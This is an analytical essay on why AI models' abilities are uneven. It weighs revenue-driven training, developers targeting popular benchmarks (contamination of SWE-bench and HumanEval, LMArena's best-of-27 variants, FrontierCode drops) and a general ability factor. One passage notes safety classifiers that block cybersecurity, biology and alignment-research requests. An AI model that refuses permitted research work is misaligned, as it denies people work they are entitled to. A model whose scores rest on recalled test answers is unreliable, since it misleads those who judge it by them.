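OpenAI's o3 and Codex, both from 2025, allow a closer comparison. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Codex Team* describes o3 as great at competitive programming and Codex as tuned by reinforcement learning for everyday professional work. The first Codex agent ran on a version of o3, so the two shared most of their training, and tests can check both kinds of programming. One would expect this sort of difference if developers' choices matter, though the podcast gives no measurements of it.

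Karpathy sees a similar gap within coding. He complains that agents write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he asked models to simplify a very small program for training a language model, they couldn't do it. He suspects that reinforcement learning includes no good reward for elegant code, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one. But elegance is harder to check than correctness, so this example fits the first view about equally well.

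### What people use and what they pay for

If companies trained for whatever people do most with their products, everyday writing and advice would have received the most effort. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al.), a study of messages from consumer accounts. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages, more than any other use. The study excluded business accounts and companies that build on OpenAI's models, so it understates programming.

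Among Anthropic's customers, by contrast, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of business traffic through the company's programming interface, according to its Economic Index report of the same month. Heavy use and commercial value therefore coincide at Anthropic, which makes OpenAI the more informative case.

Coding brings in a lot of money. In February 2026 Anthropic put the annualized revenue of its coding agent, Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion, up from $1 billion in November 2025. The company's total annualized revenue that February was $14 billion. The Claude Code figure leaves out what other companies paid to run Claude inside their own coding tools.

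OpenAI's effort seems to have followed revenue more than use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2026 that the company had let writing quality slip in GPT-5.2 while concentrating on reasoning and coding. OpenAI also left its voice assistant on an old model, although voice was popular. By July 2026 more than 150 million people a week were speaking to ChatGPT through features such as voice conversation and dictation.

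But coding is also easier to check than writing, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of revenue from that of easy checking. Work that is valuable but hard to check is a better test.

### Valuable work that models still do badly

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say their benchmark covers only some industries because they believe the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves. When they released the results in November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law.

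Commercial value alone has evidently not made models good at these tasks. But the low score doesn't show that developers have neglected them. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that are hard for current models, and they discuss the expertise needed to write ones that a model solves less than 20% of the time. The benchmark also includes software engineering, which developers have trained for heavily. Models can score low on deliberately difficult tasks while improving rapidly at the ordinary work of a bank or law firm.

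We can learn more from the differences between models than from their average. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering. Models from the same family sometimes had very similar strengths and weaknesses. If only task difficulty mattered, every company's models should have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses.

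Part of this pattern comes from safety measures, not from training for ability. Some models have classifiers that block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, which lowers their scores there. Kan and colleagues think weaker classifiers probably explain Gemini's lead in biology. Developers also choose to add these classifiers, but they restrict what a model will do, so the lower scores don't measure what it could do without them. The differences in chip design and materials science are harder to explain this way.

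Developers may soon put serious effort into this work. Kan and colleagues built GDPx with 14 specialised data companies, and they credit start-ups that make reinforcement-learning environments with much of the recent improvement on specialist benchmarks. If developers buy such environments for finance and law, their models' scores in those fields should rise faster than their scores on equally difficult work that nobody pays to train them for. Slow progress despite heavy spending would count against the view.

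### Whether ability or investment came first

Companies may also sell coding tools because their models were already good at code. Ability would then have led to revenue, and the link between them would not show that commercial choices produced the ability.

The early history of coding models supports some of this objection. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, reports that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. This unexpected ability encouraged OpenAI to develop the original Codex, a system for completing lines of code, in 2021. But most of the useful ability came after that investment. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 programming problems in the paper's test, while Codex, after additional training on public code, solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem.

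From then on, better models probably brought in customers, whose money paid for more training on code, which improved the models further. In such a cycle it makes little sense to ask whether ability or revenue is the cause in general, but one can still ask how much a particular decision contributed.

To answer that, researchers would need dated records of how well a model did at a task before the company committed to that task, when the company started buying data or assigning staff, and what it expected to earn. The most informative decisions would be those with a cause outside the model, such as a rival's success or a large contract in an area where the company's model was weak. If the model then improved much faster in that area than on similar tasks, researchers could credit the decision. If it had been improving just as fast before the decision, the company had probably noticed a trend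 and built a product around it.

Smaller companies could provide another test. Karpathy told start-up founders that they could build training environments for valuable, checkable tasks the large developers have ignored, and train a model themselves. If a small company can cheaply make a model strong in an area where models were weak, neglect was the main obstacle, but if several well-funded attempts fail, the task itself is probably hard.

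## The view that developers train towards popular benchmarks

Companies have a reason to improve their models at some tasks that no customer pays for, because they publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and journalists, investors and possible customers compare these with rivals' scores. According to a lecture from the RLHF Book, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, people who train models also use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the version to release.

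A third view is that developers treat high scores on popular benchmarks as goals in themselves. *Benchmark targeting* means choosing data, training or submissions to raise the score on a known test. If it is common, models will look strongest at whatever the popular tests measure, and some of that apparent strength will disappear when the test changes.

### Four routes to a higher score

Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 bugs from open-source programs, and a developer wants a better score on it.

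The crudest route is contamination, which can happen by accident because the fixes are on the web and developers collect much of the web for pretraining. The model can then recall a fix instead of working it out, which raises its score but hardly improves its ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchleaking" and distinguishes it from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer aims at a test without training on its questions.

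The developer can also train on similar problems, such as thousands of other bugs from the same programs. This makes the model better at fixing bugs, at least of that kind. It helps with other programming only if the skills transfer.

In a more elaborate method, developers build reinforcement-learning environments modelled on the test, with the same tools, the same style of instructions and the same kind of script to check the result. The model gains real skill from the practice, but it also learns habits that suit the test and may be useless elsewhere.

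Finally, the developer can train many variants of the model and submit only the one that scores best. Choosing a variant doesn't change what any of them can do. If the variants differ in ability, the winner is probably somewhat better than the rest, but part of its lead will be due to luck.

Only contamination resembles cheating in an exam, and outsiders usually see nothing but the final score.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

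SWE-bench Verified shows how several of these problems can build up in one benchmark. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers had checked its 500 tasks, which come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. The benchmark became the standard measure of coding ability, and the leading companies competed over small differences in scores.

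OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details missing from the description, such as the name of a new function, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

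The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share of the 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 legitimately, the highest score possible without cheating would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

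OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is uncertain. The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six months of progress that prompted the audit. Memorization could easily change which of several leading models ranks first. The audit gives much less reason to think that memorization produced most of an 80% score, because most of the problems are fairly easy. Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the problems in under an hour each.

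The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may want this because a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals' models look better than they are. But OpenAI's evidence was just as damaging to its own model.

Even an honest pass on SWE-bench was weaker evidence of usable code than many people assumed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review 296 changes written by AI. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the tests. Maintainers would reject some passing changes even if developers did not target the benchmark, because maintainers care about more than the tests check.

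OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its automated review counted 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and the human reviewers counted 34.1%. Even if only 27.4% were broken, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed broken ones making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of those had tests that were too lenient, and on others the model must have guessed or already known what the tests required.

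### How much of a score is recall

Qin and colleagues found much more direct evidence of contamination in base models. They gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after they answered it. Some models then wrote the next questions in the benchmark, in the right order and with the right answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

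The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which recited 96.3% of HumanEval, the programming test OpenAI used for the original Codex, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K, which shows that contamination on the scale of Baidu's model is avoidable.

Qin and colleagues counted every leaked question as wrong to see how much those questions contributed to the models' scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost 1.3, 1.5 and 5.0 points.

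This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it also remembers. A gentler check, using the published figures, is to compare ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it recited with its accuracy on the rest. On GSM8K, it got about 92% of the recited questions right and 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it got 99% and 97%. These gaps suggest that recall added only a few points, but they could understate its effect, because ERNIE may well have trained on the other questions too without reciting them in this experiment.

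Contamination may also enter during post-training. Qin and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. On 9 of 63 tasks, its output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 task for its predecessor. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions for this task, its output included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test uses, although the instructions contain none. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, and an automatic judge counted the matches, so some may be coincidences, but coincidence does not easily explain the difference between the two versions.

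### Environments inspired by tests

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a subtler process in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said developers hardly had to choose their data for pretraining, because they used everything they could get. For reinforcement learning they do have to choose, and every company has teams that build new environments. He said these teams want the next model to score well on release day, so they ask what kind of training would help with the tests.

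Sutskever thought that developers mostly train towards benchmarks inadvertently. He argued that this, combined with poor transfer, could explain why models do so much better on tests than in practice. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. His account relies partly on what he had heard about other companies, and he gave no measurements.

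*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, describes how a developer could target one influential measurement. METR estimates time horizons from a set of tasks of different lengths. During 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, but only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. METR had published short descriptions of its tasks, and most of the tasks around that length involved cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models. To target the measurement, a developer could have bought more practice problems in those two subjects.

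That range has 14 tasks, so solving one more raises the success rate in it by seven percentage points. Small differences in accuracy can also produce large differences in time horizon. One commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5, although their overall scores were about 75% and 70%.

The post does not accuse any company of doing this, but argues that developers already train heavily in both subjects for other reasons, so METR's tasks happen to measure what developers are working on. METR staff replied that the exponential trend in time horizons doesn't depend on the type of curve METR fits to the results. But one of them, who had helped write METR's original paper, agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons for caution. A model trained in this way would really be better at cybersecurity and machine learning,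 but it might not have improved as much at other long tasks.

### The best of 27 variants

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard based on votes. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

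Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard shortly before the release. LMArena let a few companies do this and publish only the score they liked best. (Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

Simple statistics show how much a company could gain by luck alone. Suppose all the variants are equally good, and their measured scores vary around the true value μ with a standard deviation of σ because each gets a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected best score among n variants is

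E(best of n) = μ + c_n · σ, where c_n = ∫ n · x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The value of c_n is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score about two standard deviations too high.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues indicates the size of σ. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, σ is about 11, and the best of 27 copies would gain about 21 points. That could lift a model several places, although a 21-point lead means winning only about 53% of the votes. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and got larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100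 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

Real variants differ in quality. If their true scores vary as much as the measurement error, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 15.6, and the best of 27 should score about 31 points above the average. Half of that lead would be real and half would be luck. The company would have found a better model, but only in the sense that it wins more votes.

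Luck of this size cannot explain a fall from 2nd place to 32nd. Voters must have liked the experimental Maverick much more than the released one, which suggests that Meta had tuned the experimental version for this kind of contest.

Tuning a model towards the leaderboard works well. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of leaderboard data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the leaderboard's users. A language model judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy without leaderboard data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The leaderboard data did not raise their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

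Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. That conclusion may be too strong. Practice with users' requests would teach a model few new facts, but it may have made the better-trained copies more helpful to ordinary users as well. A fairer test would use requests from people who had never visited the leaderboard.

### FrontierCode

In October 2026 the coding company Cognition published a harder version of its FrontierCode benchmark. Maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks and grading criteria, and a code change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists results on the old and new versions for eight models, including Cognition's own SWE-2.

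| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The top six models scored within 7.6 points of each other on version 1.1 but were spread over 21.6 points on version 2.0. The models with the biggest drops may have trained towards the old version, but the wider spread alone doesn't prove it.

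But the new version is also harder. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Longer and stricter tasks could show differences between models that the old version did not show.

The pattern of the scores mostly supports this second explanation. The seven models other than SWE-2 all score within 1.6 points of a straight line, on which each extra point on version 1.1 goes with about 2.6 more points on version 2.0. If targeting had caused the drops, the pattern would probably be more irregular, since seven companies are unlikely to have targeted the old version in such close proportion to how weak their models were. Leaks are also an unlikely cause, because AI Beat (2026) reported that Cognition was withholding the tasks from public release.

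SWE-2 is the only one of the eight models whose drop needs a special explanation. The line predicts a score of about 34% on version 2.0, nearly ten points more than it scored. Cognition knows better than anyone what FrontierCode tasks look like, so it could have trained SWE-2 on similar ones without using the test itself, and perhaps without meaning to target it. SWE-2 may also just be weak at large changes, and eight models are too few to settle the matter.

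### Fresh, private and altered tests

The best defence of benchmark scores is that models often do well on questions they can't have seen. For example, no training set contained the answers to the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the leading ones scored about the same on both sets.

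For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 problems that take careful reasoning but little specialist knowledge, and kept them all private until they had tested the models. In one problem, a letter dated 1955 has a ZIP code in its letterhead, and the model should notice that ZIP codes did not exist until 1963. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about one unit higher with its reasoning mode on than off, on a scale where the best and worst results were about three units apart, so its reasoning clearly helps with unfamiliar problems.

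The most useful recent comparison for measuring how much familiarity inflates benchmark scores uses altered versions of the same tasks, because an entirely new benchmark may differ in difficulty from the old one. The original tasks come from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote them from scratch to limit contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and adjusts the tests to match. One change is to require lowercase file names.

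Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, in which case familiarity doesn't explain the whole drop. But the altered tasks still resemble the originals, so a model that knows the originals may have kept part of its advantage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports a similar result. The accuracy of six older models fell by an average of 7.0 points when 100 MMLU questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly.

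Both coding models kept more than four-fifths of their scores. Losses of 13 to 16 points could reorder a leaderboard, but they are much too small to explain why GPT-6 Astra does so much better at research mathematics than at everyday scenes. If benchmark targeting helps explain that gap, it must do so mainly by making models actually better at the kinds of task in popular tests.

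## The view that general ability rises across the board

New models usually improve at many things at once, such as research mathematics, programming, science questions and operating office software. A fourth view explains this by a single factor, general ability, which rises from one generation of models to the next. On this view, most of what a model can do comes from general ability, and training aimed at particular tasks adds only smaller gains on those tasks.

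### Learning to predict

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers' many methods mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, pretraining (Pachocki, 2026). Predicting text well takes many skills, including some mathematics for the next line of a proof and some grasp of people for the next line of a play. Developers don't have to select these skills one at a time. An early example is GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs, which its developers hadn't planned.

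Pachocki tracks progress with *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in this formula, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 40%, then to 47%.

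The timing favours this view. Developers were already using RLVR on mathematics by January 2025, but the famous proofs came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That measurement does not involve verifiers. However, OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, so the fall may partly reflect more or better code in the pretraining data, which would again be a developer's choice.

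Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), relays Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index of general capability.

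| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but scored well below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

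So post-training can add much more than a small improvement. A defender of the common factor can reasonably reply that learning to reason is itself a general improvement, since it helps with many kinds of problem. But they would then have to give up the idea that nearly all of a model's ability comes from prediction.

### Open-ended work at Anthropic

If ability depended mainly on automatic checking, models should lag at work that is hard to check. But in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that every capability it could measure, including vaguer ones such as code quality, had followed the same curve, and that it had not yet seen the curve bend.

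Part of the evidence comes from staff sessions with Claude Code. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The rate could therefore also have risen because engineers trusted the agent more and corrected it less, or because they changed what they asked for.

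Open-ended tasks can also be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. The engineer had given Claude very little information, but anyone could confirm that the crashes stopped. The 76% is good evidence that models now cope with vague instructions, but weaker evidence that they do well at work whose quality is hard to judge.

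Anthropic's test of research judgement comes closer to that. The company took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

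That gain amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments. It is probably real, but the level is easy to misread because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. The company says this is not a like-for-like comparison between models and people. To check the judge for bias, it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

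For a rough calculation combining the two results, suppose that every moment in a researcher's day is either a detour or a strong move, and that the model wins 64% of the comparisons after detours and 20% of those after strong moves. The model would then suggest the better step more than half the time only if detours made up over 68% of the moments. Anthropic writes that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, though it suspects that "research taste" may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

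### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers need to compare many models on many benchmarks to establish that abilities rise together in general; one company's internal tests are not enough. Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, so the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts all the models on a single scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

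The index adapts a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them as follows:

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

Reward models and Elo ratings use the same kind of curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

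A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models that were never given the same test can be compared through other models that were given both models' tests. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic keeps its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Kaplan's comparison uses that version.

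The best statistical argument for a common factor is that the single scale fits the scores well. The differences between domains also look small next to the overall rise. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the six-point gap amounts to about five months of progress.

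### What factor analysis finds

The index assumes a single scale, whereas factor analysis estimates how many scales the scores need. The usual version, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, independent of the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

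In 2025 the researcher Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In his article for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. This component looks like general ability because every benchmark in the published list counts positively towards it, with weights between 0.19 and 0.30.

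The second component is only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. Burnham could not name it until a colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on it all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic was known to be concentrating on coding agents at the time, and without a similar effort in mathematics, its models had not become exceptional at it.

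Other analyses give different numbers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' results on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in tests of human intelligence. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study found a single general factor and another found three.

Even 90% would not prove that the abilities have a common cause. Suppose that five skills have nothing in common except that developers work on all of them, so that each improves every year. If the yearly trend spreads the models' scores three times as widely as everything else does, any two skills will have a correlation of 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9. When k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component accounts for a share of

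(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

which is 92% for five tests. Among models released in the same month, the trend would disappear and the share would fall to 20%.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. The median was only somewhat higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68). Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks.

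Krakauer compared models of about the same age on four benchmarks, which removes part of the trend. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. One would expect this drop if reinforcement learning had made profiles more uneven. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

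Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Burnham treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

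Claude's relative weakness in mathematics did not last, since Levent Alpöge used Claude models to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. General progress could have closed the gap, or Anthropic could have started training Claude more heavily on mathematics. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another can distinguish these explanations much better than correlations can.

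A more basic difficulty with using a common factor to explain uneven abilities is that factor analysis compares models with each other, while a capability profile compares a model's results across tasks. GPT-6 Astra is among the best models at both research mathematics and questions about everyday scenes, as a common factor predicts, but it gets nearly everything right on one test and about half on the other. If every model does badly on a benchmark, the index records the benchmark as difficult and shows no weakness in the models. Scores on all tasks could therefore rise together while the gap between tasks stays the same.

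### Which tasks get a benchmark

The index can only include work that someone has made into a scored benchmark. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet close to their maximum score. It also needs results between 0 and 1, so it leaves out leaderboards that rank models by votes, such as WebDev Arena. Nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, as Wei noted, so an index built from them mostly shows that different kinds of checkable task improve together, which would be true even if models were not improving at uncheckable work.

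Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark designers naturally adapt their tests to distinguish between current models. After reasoning models appeared, many new tests covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are those models' strengths. A general scale made from these tests gives extra weight to the same strengths.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability. Lewis thinks the change in tests may account for some of that acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, which is consistent with this explanation, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

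### A curve with a lower plateau

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Anthropic in June 2026 that performance on tasks without automatic checks may follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. Anthropic's observation that no curve has begun to flatten yet doesn't rule this out, because two such curves can look alike for a long time.

The success rate on open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months. An S-shaped curve through both points could level off at 100% or at 80%. Six months later, the first curve would be at about 97% and the second at about 80%. Anthropic's graph has more points, but they are all from the period before the curves would separate clearly. The curves should have separated by November 2026, so a newer figure for the same kind of task would be a useful test.

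### The missing unit

Claiming that two abilities follow the same curve also requires a unit for comparing them, and Lewis argues that no natural one exists. Somebody who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets 4, but not 50% better. Test scores can rank models, but they don't measure how much the models differ in ability.

Time horizons are measured in a real unit, minutes, but give odd results when treated as amounts of ability. METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. In doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3, compared with the roughly eight it took to get from one minute to 293. Whether progress looks explosive or steady therefore depends only on the choice of scale.

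Epoch AI says its index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this spacing comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and that other shapes could fit the data about as well. Lewis considers the ranking of the models much more secure than the distances between them.

Anthropic's figures have the same problem. On the index's type of curve, the rise from 26% to 76% in open-ended coding is a change of 2.2 in α · C, and the rise from 51% to 64% in research judgement is a change of 0.54. To convert these changes into capability gains, we would have to divide each by its test's slope, which nobody has published. If coding had ARC-AGI's slope and judgement had WeirdML's, coding would have gained about 10 points and judgement about 7. If the slopes were swapped, the gains would be about 27 and 3. So judgement could be improving nearly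 two-thirds as fast as coding or less than a tenth as fast.

Comparisons with people avoid some of this trouble, because they only require ranking a model against a person. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and a computer checks both the speed and the results. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In research judgement, where no such check exists, Claude models still rarely improved on a researcher's choices when those were already strong. So at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, models were stronger relative to people in checkable work, whether or not the two kinds of work were improving at the same rate.

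## The view that some tasks are harder in themselves

A fifth view is that some tasks are harder than others for any learner. Developers could then put the same effort into every task and still get a model with uneven abilities.

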